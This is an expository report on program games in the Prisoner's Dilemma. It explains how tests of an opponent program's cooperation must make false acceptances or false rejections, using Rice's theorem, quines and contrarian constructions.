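# Tests for whether an opponent program cooperates, and the errors they cannot avoid

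## What is a cooperation test, and how can it be wrong?

A cooperation test is a procedure that reads an opponent program's source code and accepts or rejects it as a cooperator. Players use these tests in program games, where each player submits a program that receives the source code of the other player's program and returns an action. Game theorists study program games because they make cooperation possible where ordinary games do not. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players would both gain from cooperating, but each has a reason to defect, so players who choose their actions directly end in mutual defection. In a program game, a player can instead submit a conditional cooperator, a program that cooperates only if the opponent passes a cooperation test.

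A cooperation test can go wrong by accepting a program that then defects, or by rejecting a program that would have cooperated. Computability theory shows that no test can halt on every opponent and avoid both errors. The designer of a conditional cooperator must therefore allow one of them, and known designs differ in which error they allow.

R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 first showed that programs that read each other can cooperate, and Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004 showed it again, according to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022). *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2013) credits Howard with the concept and Tennenholtz with its formal treatment. Tennenholtz had in mind software agents on the Internet, such as the proxies that bid for users in eBay auctions. *Cooperative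 and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) applies the same model to human institutions, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program reads another's code.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) illustrates the dilemma with two programmers who each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Allowing the use is cooperation (C) and refusing it is defection (D). Both programmers are better off if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does best by defecting while the other cooperates, and worst by cooperating while the other defects.

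The payoffs used throughout this report come from *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026). The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Opponent plays C | Opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|
| **Player plays C** | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
| **Player plays D** | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

Against a cooperator, a player gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. Against a defector, a player gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defection is therefore better whatever the opponent does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Yet both players prefer mutual cooperation, which gives each of them 2, to mutual defection, which gives each of them 0. The game is one-shot, meaning the players meet only once, so neither can punish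 the other later.

Other authors use different payoffs, and Oesterheld's, for instance, are each 1 higher than those above. The order of the payoffs makes the game a Prisoner's Dilemma. An outcome such as (C,D) lists the action of the program under discussion first, so (C,D) means that this program cooperated while its opponent defected. The program is then exploited and receives −1.

### Programs that read each other

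Tennenholtz builds the program game on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a list of instructions for a machine to execute and a file that other programs can open and compare with other files. Let p(q) be the action that program p returns when it receives the source code of program q. When p meets q, the outcome is the pair (p(q), q(p)), and the two players collect the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs for that pair. Each program receives only the other's source code and does not observe the other's action before returning its own.

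A program may also run forever and return nothing, so a definition of the game has to handle that case. Tennenholtz restricts the players to a language without loops, in which every program halts. Oesterheld assigns a default action, such as D, to a program that doesn't halt. Duclaux and colleagues admit only collections of programs that halt against one another. A program is total if it halts with an answer on every input, and a cooperation test must be total to always give a verdict.

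A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the game of choosing programs, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. The simplest programs ignore the opponent's program. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the one that always returns C CooperateBot and the one that always returns D DefectBot. Two CooperateBots are not a program equilibrium, because either player could switch to DefectBot and get 3 instead of 2. Two DefectBots are a program equilibrium, because no program gets more than 0 against DefectBot.

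The program that changes the picture is the one Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot. It compares the opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two texts are identical, and otherwise defects. As *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) points out, this same program appears in all four of the early works, from McAfee to Tennenholtz. The outcomes among the three programs, with the row program's action first, are these:

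| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | (C,C) | (C,D) | (C,D) |
| **DefectBot** | (D,C) | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **CliqueBot** | (D,C) | (D,D) | (C,C) |

Tennenholtz proved that two CliqueBots form a program equilibrium. If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player receives 2. If one player submits anything else, the texts differ, so the remaining CliqueBot defects. The player who switched then receives 0 at best and −1 at worst, a loss of at least 2 points. This equilibrium produces mutual cooperation in a game played only once, without an outside party to enforce a promise.

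Tennenholtz extends the result to every finite game. Program equilibria can produce any payoffs the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random, provided each player gets at least the amount that the others cannot prevent them from getting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, that minimum is 0, because a defector never receives less. The programs used to prove this again compare source texts and punish whoever submitted a different one.

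These results show what players can sustain, but not what a rational player ought to do. Barasz and colleagues note that Ken Binmore, who in the 1980s analysed players as Turing machines that exchange their code numbers before play, still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational. Access to source code adds a cooperative equilibrium, but mutual defection remains a program equilibrium too.

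### How a program contains its own text

CliqueBot needs its own source code to compare with the opponent's. Many authors assume it has access to this code. In the Python code of Critch and colleagues, for example, every agent stores its source as an attribute. But the game itself gives each program only its opponent's code, and Nakayama remarks in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma* that the existence of a self-recognising program is then not trivial. Pasting a program's full text into the program itself makes the program longer, so the pasted text no longer matches it.

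Programmers avoid this with a quine, a program that reproduces its own source. The programmer writes the whole program with a blank where the copy should go, and stores this incomplete text in the program as data. When the program runs, it fills the blank in the stored text with a quoted copy of that same text, which produces the complete program, character for character.

The general guarantee is a theorem of computability theory, the second recursion theorem. Number all programs, and write φₑ for the function that program number e computes. For any computable function f of two arguments, the theorem gives a number e such that

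φₑ(x) = f(e, x) for every input x.

In other words, if a function can be computed from a program's number and its input, some program computes that function using its own number. For CliqueBot, let f(e, x) be C when x = e and D otherwise. The theorem then yields a program that cooperates with its own number and defects against every other. Nakayama adds that there are infinitely many such e, and so infinitely many different CliqueBots.

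### Accepting, rejecting and being wrong

A cooperation test checks whether an opponent program q cooperates with the program p that runs the test. The correct verdict is "accept" when q(p) = C and "reject" when q(p) = D. The two possible verdicts and the opponent's two possible moves give four cases. The table shows the outcome and payoffs in each case, assuming that p cooperates exactly when its test accepts.

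| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Test accepts** | correct acceptance: (C,C), pays 2 | false acceptance: (C,D), pays −1 |
| **Test rejects** | false rejection: (D,C), pays 3 | correct rejection: (D,D), pays 0 |

Suppose a program cooperates if its test accepts the opponent and defects otherwise. The outcome is then (C,D) exactly when the test accepts an opponent that defects, which is a false acceptance. It is (D,C) exactly when the test rejects an opponent that cooperates, which is a false rejection. A perfect test, which makes neither error, would therefore leave only the outcomes (C,C) and (D,D). Rice's theorem, a result of computability theory, rules out a perfect test that halts against arbitrary programs.

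A sound test has no false acceptances, and a complete test has no false rejections. Either property is easy to achieve alone. A test that rejects every program is sound, and a program acting on it is DefectBot. A test that accepts every program is complete, and a program acting on it is CooperateBot.

How often these trivial tests err depends on the opponents they meet. Duclaux and colleagues worked out the outcomes for all pairs in a library of eight programs, including DefectBot and CooperateBot. Five of the eight cooperate with CooperateBot, so its test, which accepts everyone, makes three false acceptances. Only two cooperate with DefectBot, so its test, which rejects everyone, makes two false rejections. DefectBot's test therefore makes fewer errors on this library, although DefectBot never cooperates.

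Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. A program that acts on its test is unexploitable exactly when the test is sound. CliqueBot is unexploitable because it accepts only exact copies of itself, which cooperate with it. But its test is far from complete, since it rejects CooperateBot, which would have cooperated.

"Error" is a slightly odd word for a false rejection, because the program that wrongly rejects a cooperator collects 3, the highest payoff in the game. The verdict is still false, and the cooperator's designer receives −1 where DefectBot would have secured 0. A designer who expects the rejection has no reason to submit a cooperator. Barasz and colleagues treat defecting against CooperateBot as the correct play, since CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does. The table records only whether the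 verdict matched the behaviour. Whether a false rejection is worth avoiding depends on the designer's aims and on who else is submitting programs.

### Two CliqueBots that differ by one comment

The table does not count one kind of failure as an error on either side. Suppose two versions of CliqueBot are identical except that one has an added comment, a line of text that a computer skips when it runs the program. Each program has access to its own complete source, finds that the opponent's source differs by one line, and defects. The outcome is (D,D), and each player receives 0, whereas two identical copies would have earned 2 each. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses a change of this kind to show how fragile Tennenholtz's equilibrium is.

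In missed mutual cooperation, both programs defect, though both would have cooperated had they recognised each other. Neither test gives a wrong verdict, because each program correctly predicts that the other will defect. In a false rejection, by contrast, one test wrongly rejects a program that cooperates, and that program loses by cooperating. Missed mutual cooperation leaves the players with a combined payoff of 0, the lowest of any outcome, compared with 2 after a false rejection.

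Which of the two failures occurs depends on whether the program's stored text includes the comment. Suppose the second player starts from a finished quine and adds the comment outside the stored text. When this program runs, it reconstructs the version without the comment, finds that this matches its opponent, the original CliqueBot, and cooperates. The original finds that the texts differ and defects. This is a false rejection by the original, and the player who added the harmless comment receives −1. The altered program also defects against its own copies, because their text includes the comment and its reconstruction does not. Nakayama calls a program self-sacrificing if it defects against itself and cooperates with some other program, and proves that every self-recognising program exploits some self-sacrificing program.

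Differing comments are enough to break the match, and so are larger differences. Critch observes that a version in C++ and a version in Python will defect against each other. Barasz and colleagues point out that two CliqueBots will also fail to match if they number formulas differently. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes two programmers from different communities who write slightly different versions, which then defect against each other. Since there are infinitely many CliqueBots, two players who both choose the idea must still write the same text. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques".

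One remedy is to give the program a list of other source codes to accept, but the designer must choose the list carefully. Suppose one player adds the other's CliqueBot to the list and the other player changes nothing. The edited program now cooperates with the old CliqueBot, which still defects because the edited source code differs from its own. The edit has replaced missed mutual cooperation with a false acceptance, and the player who made it scores one point less than before. Barasz and colleagues therefore require that every program on the list would cooperate with the edited version.

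The players cannot each add the other's full text to their own program, because each program would then have to be longer than the other. They can use a rule instead of a list. For example, both programs could delete all comments from both texts before comparing them. The two CliqueBots above would then match, but the C++ and Python versions would still differ. Nakayama treats the general case, in which an algorithm can check whether two programs are kin. He proves that some programs can recognise their kin and cooperate with them, but that none of these programs can recognise a member of another such class. Such rules let more programs cooperate, but the designers still decide beforehand which programs qualify.

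### A verdict about itself

CliqueBot compares texts and does not try to predict what the opponent will do. A test that does try faces a difficulty that ordinary program analysis does not, because whether q cooperates depends on whom q is playing. In the library of Duclaux and colleagues, TitForTatBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, while DBot does the reverse. A test that belongs to CooperateBot would therefore be right to reject DBot, but a test that belongs to DefectBot would be wrong to do so.

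When program p tests whether program q cooperates, the correct verdict depends on q(p), the action q takes after reading p's source code. That code includes the test, so changing the test may change q's action. The correct verdict can also depend on the verdict p reaches, because q may predict from p's code what p will do and act on that prediction.

Suppose p and q are conditional cooperators, and each has a test that is right about the other. Then each cooperates if the other does and defects if the other defects. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy these conditions, so correctness alone does not determine whether they get 2 each or nothing. The simplest case is a program playing its copy. CliqueBot accepts its copy, and the copy cooperates. DefectBot, taken as a program whose test rejects everyone, rejects its copy, and the copy defects. In both cases, the verdict is correct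 because the program reached it.

Van der Hoek and colleagues look for fixed points, which are combinations of actions in which every program's action fits its conditions on the others. Barasz and colleagues raise the related objection that many interesting cases have several fixed points or none, so the method is not an algorithm that a program could run to pick an action. Having none is worse for a test. If q works out what p will do and does the opposite, q defects if p accepts it and cooperates if p rejects it, so neither verdict can be correct.

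Simply running the opponent does not avoid this circularity. If p decides by running q on p's source code, and q decides by running p on q's source code, then p runs q, which runs p, and so on, and neither ever returns an answer. Searching for a proof about the opponent leads to a similar circularity. DUPOC(k), short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", cooperates only if it finds a proof of at most k symbols that the opponent cooperates with it. Against a copy of itself, it cooperates only if it first finds a proof that it cooperates.

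"Sound" and "complete" also have meanings in logic, which matter for programs that search for proofs. A proof system is sound if every statement it proves is true. If DUPOC(k) searches in a sound proof system, every opponent it proves to cooperate does cooperate, so the test has no false acceptances. The logical meaning of "complete" does not carry over to cooperation tests in this way. A proof system is complete if it proves every statement that is true in all the mathematical structures its axioms describe. Logicians use the word differently when they call ordinary arithmetic incomplete, which means that some of its statements can be neither proved nor disproved. Duclaux and colleagues use "complete" in the first of these senses, and they add that soundness and completeness both presuppose a hypothesis whose truth can be judged independently of the search for its proof. A DUPOC program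 facing its own copy does not meet that condition, because whether it cooperates depends on whether its search succeeds.

A complete proof system therefore does not guarantee a complete test. There is an easy proof that CooperateBot cooperates, and any proof system that can reason about programs will contain it, but the proof still takes some number of symbols to write down. Critch notes that a program of the DUPOC type defects against CooperateBot when its limit k is too small for that proof to fit. The outcome is then (D,C), a false rejection of the simplest cooperator.

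## Why does Rice's theorem rule out a perfect test?

Raising the limit k lets DUPOC(k) recognise CooperateBot, but no such adjustment makes the test right about every program. A theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 rules out a perfect test. It generalises the unsolvability of the halting problem.

### The halting problem

The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program eventually stops on a given input. No program can do this correctly in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024) present the usual proof in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* It begins by supposing that some procedure always gives the right answer. One could then write a program R that reads the text of any program X and uses the procedure to check whether X halts when given its own text. If X does halt, R enters an endless loop, and otherwise R stops.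 When R reads its own text, it therefore halts exactly if it does not halt, which is a contradiction, so the procedure cannot exist.

Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Alan Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu find neither the problem nor the self-referential proof there. Turing designed his machines to run forever, and he proved that no procedure can tell which of them print infinitely many digits. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential proof in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958.

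Some cases of the halting problem are as hard as famous open questions. Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742, is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A program that checks these even numbers in order, and stops if it finds one that is not such a sum, halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues (2025), in *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value*, report a version with only 25 states, or internal settings, for a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape.

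### Rice's theorem

*Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems* (Rice, 1953) extended the result from halting to almost every question about what programs do. In its usual modern form, the theorem concerns semantic properties, which depend only on what output, if any, a program gives for each input. A property is trivial if every program has it or none does. By Rice's theorem, no program that always halts can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given nontrivial semantic property.

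Rice proved his theorem for properties of the set of numbers a program outputs. The version that applies to cooperation tests is about properties of a program's inputs and outputs.

Let p be the program that runs the test. The test must decide whether a program returns C when given the source code of p. This property is semantic, because it depends only on the program's output on one particular input, and nontrivial, because CooperateBot has it and DefectBot lacks it. By Rice's theorem, no total test accepts exactly the programs that cooperate with p.

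### From halting to cooperation

A direct proof shows where the difficulty comes from. It is a reduction, meaning that it turns any perfect cooperation test into a solution of the halting problem. Take any program M that needs no input. (A program that needs an input can have it written into its text.) From M, construct an opponent Q that does the following:

1. Ignore the source code of p.
2. Run M.
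3. If M halts, return C.

| | What Q does against p | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **M halts** | returns C | accept |
| **M runs forever** | never returns an action | reject |

Suppose that a program p has a perfect test, which always halts and accepts exactly the programs that cooperate with p. We could then find out whether any program M halts by writing a program Q that first runs M and then cooperates with p. Q cooperates exactly when M halts, so the test's answer for Q would tell us whether M halts. The test would therefore solve the halting problem. No program can do that, so p has no perfect test.

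If M is the program that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, Q cooperates if and only if the conjecture is false. A perfect test would therefore have to settle the conjecture to classify Q, a program a few lines long.

Q's behavior does not depend on p, so Q does not predict or react to the test. A test therefore fails even against opponents that treat every other program the same way, and this difficulty is separate from the circularity that arises when two programs each try to predict the other.

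### The premises of the argument

Rice's theorem covers questions about a program's behaviour, so it doesn't apply to CliqueBot's test, which compares texts instead of predicting the opponent's action. Van der Hoek and colleagues consider a test in which a program cooperates if the opponent behaves as it does, whatever the opponent's text. They set this test aside because no procedure can decide in general whether two programs behave alike. The construction above shows why, since Q behaves like CooperateBot if and only if M halts.

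Rice's theorem also requires that some opponents cooperate with p and others do not. If every permitted opponent cooperated with p, a test that accepts everyone would be perfect. Designers can therefore make a perfect test possible by restricting which programs may enter the game, and some restrictions allow one even when the opponents differ.

The table also relies on the convention that a program that never returns an action does not cooperate. The rule that Oesterheld mentions, which assigns D to such a program, gives the same verdicts, so the argument does not change. If the rule assigned C instead, we could change step 3 to return D. Q would then count as a cooperator exactly when M runs forever, so a perfect test would again solve the halting problem.

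The result also assumes that the test always gives an answer and that players are free to submit programs that may run forever. Dropping either assumption changes the result.

### Confirming cooperators by running them

A test that does not always have to answer can run the opponent on p's source code. It accepts if the opponent returns C, rejects if the opponent returns D, and runs forever if the opponent never returns. This test never gives a wrong verdict, and it eventually accepts every cooperator.

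A set of programs is semi-decidable if some procedure eventually confirms every member and never confirms a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. The programs that cooperate with p form such a set. Rice proved the corresponding fact for sets of outputs. We can list all programs that output a given number by running all programs side by side and adding each one to the list when it produces that number.

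The set of programs that do not cooperate with p is not semi-decidable. If a procedure could eventually confirm each non-cooperator, we could alternate its steps with those of the procedure that confirms cooperators. Every program either cooperates or does not, so one of the two procedures would eventually finish. Together they would make a perfect test that always halts, which Rice's theorem rules out.

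The hard cases are the programs that run forever, because an observer who has waited a long time cannot tell whether the program is about to finish. The observer can identify some of them by watching for repetition, since a program that returns to exactly the same configuration, with the same values in memory and the same next instruction, will loop forever. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes a tester that simulates a program for a gigantic number of steps, answers "no" if a configuration repeats, and answers "I don't know" if the time runs out. But the Goldbach program never repeats a configuration, because it keeps moving on to larger numbers.

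A deadline would ensure that the test always gives a result, but no computable rule sets a deadline late enough for every program. Let S(n) be the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with n states takes when it starts on a blank tape. If a program could compute S(n) for every n, it could run any n-state machine for S(n) steps and conclude that a machine still running will never halt. This would solve the halting problem, so no program computes S(n) for every n.

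The known values show how late a deadline would have to be. According to Blanchard and colleagues, S(4) is 107 and S(5) is 47,176,870. S(6) is larger than a tower of exponents 2^2^2^… whose height is a tower of 65,536 twos. A test that stops earlier has to guess about the programs still running, so it wrongly rejects the slow cooperators if it rejects them all and wrongly accepts the programs that never return if it accepts them all.

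Assigning D to any program that never returns moves the impossible task to the organiser of the game. Under this rule, a program that runs its opponent and returns the same action never makes a false acceptance or a false rejection, because if the opponent never returns, neither does the program, and both are assigned D. The organiser, however, would have to know which programs run forever, and a real organiser would need a time limit. The program also fails to cooperate with its own copy, because the two run each other forever and the rules assign D to both.

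### Verdicts on particular programs

Rice's theorem applies to methods that must work for every program, so a correct verdict is still possible for any particular one. Rice noted that "there will exist special methods for particular functions". People sometimes overlook this when they apply the theorem to programs that read each other. The forum post *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* uses it to argue that an agent cannot learn another's decision theory from its source code. One reply points out that a program consisting only of "return 0" plainly halts, although the halting problem is unsolvable in general. Another mentions the programming languages Idris and Coq, whose automatic checks accept only programs that halt.

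A designer can always correct a test's verdict on one program, but other failures will remain. Valmari explains why for testers for the halting problem. Every tester fails on some program. Someone can add a line that gives the right answer for that program, but the new tester also fails on some program, and the old tester failed on that one too. The same holds after every further correction, so every tester fails on infinitely many programs. For each program, though, some tester gives the right answer.

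The same reasoning works for a cooperation test whose opponents ignore p, as Q does. If the opponent reads p's source code, the added line may change the opponent's action, so the answer written into that line may no longer be correct.

It is possible to decide whether particular programs halt, even for a large set of them. To prove that S(5) is 47,176,870, Blanchard and colleagues determined whether each five-state Turing machine halts on a blank tape. They reduced about 16.7 trillion machines to 181,385,789 that represent all the others. Deciders, which are programs that each recognise certain kinds of behaviour, settled all but thirteen of these, which needed individual proofs. One of the thirteen enters an endless loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps, so no simulation could have exposed it. The proof for another takes almost 7,000 lines in the proof checker Coq. These results provide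 an exact test for opponents built from five-state machines, as Q is built from M. Some six-state cases remain open, and the researchers expect them to be mathematically hard.

Deciders can leave a case undecided. *Turing machines deciders, part I* (Blanchard, Deka and colleagues, 2025) describes deciders that return HALT, NONHALT or UNKNOWN. A program in the Prisoner's Dilemma has only two actions, so a conditional cooperator must either cooperate or defect when the result is UNKNOWN. Cooperating risks false acceptances, and defecting risks false rejections.

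### How often the hard cases occur

A test that fails on infinitely many programs could still fail rarely. Hamkins and Miasnikov proved in *The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (2006) that, for one common type of Turing machine, an algorithm can decide halting in almost every case. The tape of these machines has a left end and extends forever to the right. At each step, the machine reads a 0 or a 1, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right, and enters a new state. If it moves left from the first cell, it falls off the tape and the computation ends.

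One algorithm runs a machine with n states for at most n steps. It gives an answer if the machine halts or falls off the tape before entering any state twice. As n grows, the share of machines it gives an answer for approaches 100%.

The proof treats a machine's early steps as a random walk. A randomly chosen machine with many states is very likely to enter a new state at each of its first steps, and in a new state it is equally likely to move left or right. George Pólya had proved that a random walk on a tape with a left end eventually falls off that end with probability 1. Almost all machines therefore fall off the tape before they do anything complicated.

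The proof relies on the machine's head falling off the end of the tape, so it fails for the equally common model whose tape extends forever in both directions. A weaker result still holds for that model, because about 13.5% of machines (1/e² in the limit) have no instruction that leads to the halt state, and an algorithm can immediately detect that they never halt. Hamkins and Miasnikov asked whether their main result extends to two-way tapes. Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen (2015) reported in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* that the question was still open.

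Even for the one-way tape, the result is of little use to a designer who wants to cooperate. Hamkins and Miasnikov do not count falling off the tape as halting, so almost none of their machines halt, and opponents built from them the way Q is built from M would almost never cooperate. DefectBot's test, which rejects everyone, would be right about nearly all of these opponents but wrong about every cooperator.

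Under some other ways of writing programs, the errors do not become rare. Bienvenu and colleagues study optimal machines, which are, roughly, programming languages in which any output has a program at most a fixed number of symbols longer than in any other language. They prove that, for these languages, every algorithm fails on a positive share of programs that does not shrink to zero as the programs get longer. They also prove that there is one positive share, the same for all algorithms, such that every algorithm fails on at least that share of programs at infinitely many lengths. Both results also hold for algorithms that use random coin tosses.

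The proof uses the fact that the number of halting programs of at most n bits takes about n bits to write down, and no description of it is shorter by more than a constant. An algorithm that rarely failed would give a close estimate of this number, and a short correction would make the estimate exact. The algorithm and the correction together would then describe the number in fewer bits than the minimum, which is impossible.

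How often a tester fails can also depend on arbitrary features of a programming language's notation. Valmari imagines a version of C++ in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its text consists of spaces, and otherwise halts immediately. Every C++ program still has an equivalent in the new language, but almost all programs now halt for a trivial reason. A tester that answers "yes" for these and "I don't know" for the rest therefore fails on a vanishing share of programs, even though it can't judge any program that runs normally.

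All these shares are calculated as if programs of the same size were equally likely, but players in a program game choose their programs deliberately. A player who wants to exploit a test needs only one program that the test wrongly accepts, however rare such programs are.

### Games in which every program halts

The reduction requires opponents that may run forever, which Tennenholtz and Duclaux and colleagues both exclude in their definitions of the program game. Under such a rule, a player may submit Q only if M halts, so every permitted Q returns C, and a test that accepts them all is correct. It gives no new information about M, because anyone who knows that Q is permitted already knows that M halts.

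Rice extended his theorem to programs that halt on every input, but the extension concerns a program's whole set of outputs, such as whether it ever cooperates with anyone, rather than its output against one particular opponent. Suppose a program runs another program M for as many steps as the opponent's source code has characters, then returns C if M has halted and D otherwise. This program always halts, and it cooperates with some opponent if and only if M halts. So no test can decide in general whether a program ever cooperates, even if every program it tests halts.

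A cooperation test only has to determine what the opponent does when it reads p. If the opponent halts on every input, anyone can find this out by running it on p's source code. The reduction therefore doesn't settle whether p itself can have a perfect test when every program halts. Ruling that out requires an opponent whose action depends on what p does, and Q ignores p.

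## How is a program built that defeats a given test?

Even if every program in the game halts, no total program judges all its opponents correctly. For any total program, someone can write an opponent, called a contrarian program, that works out what that program will do to it and then does the opposite.

The resulting theorem is that for every total program P, there is a program N, which also halts on every input, such that the match between P and N ends in (C,D) or (D,C). If P cooperates exactly when its test accepts, the test has made a false acceptance in the first case and a false rejection in the second.

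The proof is a diagonal argument. In a table with the total programs P₁, P₂, … down the side and their contrarians N₁, N₂, … along the top, the construction puts an error in every cell on the diagonal, where P₁ meets N₁, P₂ meets N₂, and so on. The usual proof that the halting problem is unsolvable has the same form, since its program R does the opposite of what a supposed halting test predicts.

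### The construction

Let P be any total program. Its contrarian N does the following:

```
N(opponent):
    me = the source code of N
    move = P(me)
    if move = C: return D
    if move = D: return C
```

The proof has three steps:

1. P halts on every input, so P returns either C or D when it reads the source code of N.
2. N runs the same program P on the same text, so the value of "move" is the action P takes against N in the real match.
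3. N returns the other action. If P cooperates, the outcome is (C,D), and if P defects, the outcome is (D,C).

Step 2 assumes that P always returns the same action when it reads the same text, which is not true of a program that chooses its action at random.

The theorem also covers tests that do not control a program's action. Suppose a program runs a cooperation test and then defects whatever the verdict. The opponent can run the test on its own source code, then return D if the test accepts and C if it rejects, which makes the verdict wrong either way. Every total cooperation test therefore fails on some opponent that always halts.

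### How N obtains its own source code

N can obtain its own source code as CliqueBot does, through the second recursion theorem, which Kleene published in 1938. Let f(e, x) be the opposite of the action that P takes when it reads program e. Since P is total, f is computable, so the theorem gives a program e for which φₑ(x) = f(e, x). That program is N.

The proof of the theorem turns the quine method into a recipe for writing N. Let fill(t, v) be the text that results from putting a quoted copy of the text v into the blank in the text t. The programmer first writes a template T that contains a blank:

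```
t = ____
me = fill(t, t)
move = P(me)
return the opposite of move
```

N is the text fill(T, T), which is the template with a copy of itself in the blank. When N runs, its first line sets t to T, and its second line computes fill(T, T), which is N.

A programmer can replace the last two lines with any other computation on "me" and the input, and the program will still carry out that computation on its own text. This proves the theorem for every computable function f.

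### Ignoring the opponent or running it

N has P written into it and never looks at the opponent's source code. Another contrarian, M, runs whatever opponent it meets:

```
M(opponent):
    me = the source code of M
    move = run opponent on me
    return the opposite of move
```

M defeats every total program, so its designer does not have to know in advance which one it will play. But M does not always halt. Against a copy of itself, M runs forever, because any action it returned would have to be the opposite of the action its copy returns, and the two must be the same. M also runs forever against a program that runs its opponent and returns the same action, because each program waits for the other's result.

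| | N | M |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs it is certain to defeat** | P | every total program |
| **What its designer must know** | the source code of P | nothing about the opponent |
| **Halts on every input** | yes | no |
| **Action** | the same against every opponent | the opposite of the opponent's action |

The difference matters in games that admit only halting programs. This rule excludes M, and so does any programming language in which every program halts. Such a language cannot run every one of its own programs on every input, because a programmer could then write M in it, and M would halt on its own text and return the opposite of what it returns, which is a contradiction. N needs only a language that can replace text and include P as a subroutine, and it halts because P does. Requiring every program to halt, which made Q useless against a test, therefore does not make a perfect test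 possible when the players write P and N in the same language.

N ignores its input, so it always plays the same action. If P defects against N, then N cooperates with every opponent, behaving exactly like CooperateBot. If P cooperates with N, then N defects against every opponent, behaving exactly like DefectBot. P therefore misjudges N even though N's behaviour is as simple as possible.

If P cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot, it must treat N differently from the program that N behaves like. So a total program that gets both of these opponents right cannot judge opponents by their behaviour alone. Barasz and colleagues study agents that get both right and also respond in the same way to any two opponents that provably behave alike, but these agents depend on whether a proof of any length exists, and no total program can check that for every opponent.

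Binmore (1987), in *Modeling Rational Players*, used this kind of argument against the assumption that perfectly rational players can always predict one another. Luca Anderlini (1990) and David Canning (1992) proved related impossibility results for Turing machines that read each other's code.

### A test with a limit of 1,000 steps

LimitBot, a simple test that illustrates the construction, runs the opponent on LimitBot's own source code for at most 1,000 steps. It cooperates if the opponent returns C in that time, and defects if the opponent returns D or has not answered. LimitBot always halts, and it correctly classifies both CooperateBot and DefectBot, which answer almost at once.

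Let N be LimitBot's contrarian. N must finish running LimitBot before it can answer, and LimitBot's run includes a simulation of N. Suppose N answered after t steps, where t is at most 1,000. LimitBot would simulate all t steps, which would take it at least t steps. N would have to carry out all of LimitBot's steps and then return an action, so it would need more than t steps. This is a contradiction, so N takes more than 1,000 steps to answer.

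LimitBot therefore reaches its limit without an answer and defects. N runs the same computation, finds that LimitBot defects, and returns C. The outcome is (D,C), a false rejection. N also returns C against every other opponent, so LimitBot has defected against a program that behaves exactly like CooperateBot.

LenientBot works like LimitBot, except that it cooperates when the opponent has not returned an answer after 1,000 steps. Its contrarian takes more than 1,000 steps for the same reason. LenientBot then cooperates and the contrarian defects, which is a false acceptance.

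| | LimitBot | LenientBot |
|---|---|---|
| **No answer after 1,000 steps** | defects | cooperates |
| **Outcome against CooperateBot** | (C,C) | (C,C) |
| **Outcome against DefectBot** | (D,D) | (D,D) |
| **Outcome against its own contrarian** | (D,C) | (C,D) |
| **Payoff against its own contrarian** | 3 | −1 |

Raising the limit to a million steps would not change these outcomes, because the new program would have a new contrarian that takes more than a million steps.

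### Exchanging C and D

Duclaux and colleagues found another way to produce a mismatch, which does not require the opponent to run P. They swap C and D everywhere in P's source code and call the result the transposed program. They prove that a program and its transposed version always play opposite actions against each other.

Let P′ be the transposed version of P, and suppose that P returns C when it reads P′. Exchanging C and D throughout this computation turns P into P′. It also turns P′ into P, because a second exchange restores the original text. P′ therefore returns D when it reads P.

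TitForTatBot, for example, runs its opponent against CooperateBot and returns the opponent's action. Its transposed version does the same with DefectBot instead of CooperateBot. When the two meet, TitForTatBot cooperates because the transposed version cooperates with CooperateBot, which it does because CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot. The transposed version defects because TitForTatBot defects against DefectBot. The outcome is (C,D).

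This method works only if the programming language treats C and D alike. A program could break the symmetry by comparing the numbers that encode the two letters. Duclaux and colleagues had to design their proof system so that swapping the actions in a proof gives another proof of the same length. This let them apply the result to programs that search for proofs, such as DUPOC(k), whose transposed version is CUPOD(k). The recursion theorem does not need this symmetry.

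### Why blacklisting the contrarian fails

The designer of LenientBot could respond by adding a line that makes LenientBot defect against the exact text of its contrarian, N. N still contains the old LenientBot, so it still returns D. The outcome becomes (D,D), and LenientBot's designer receives 0 instead of −1.

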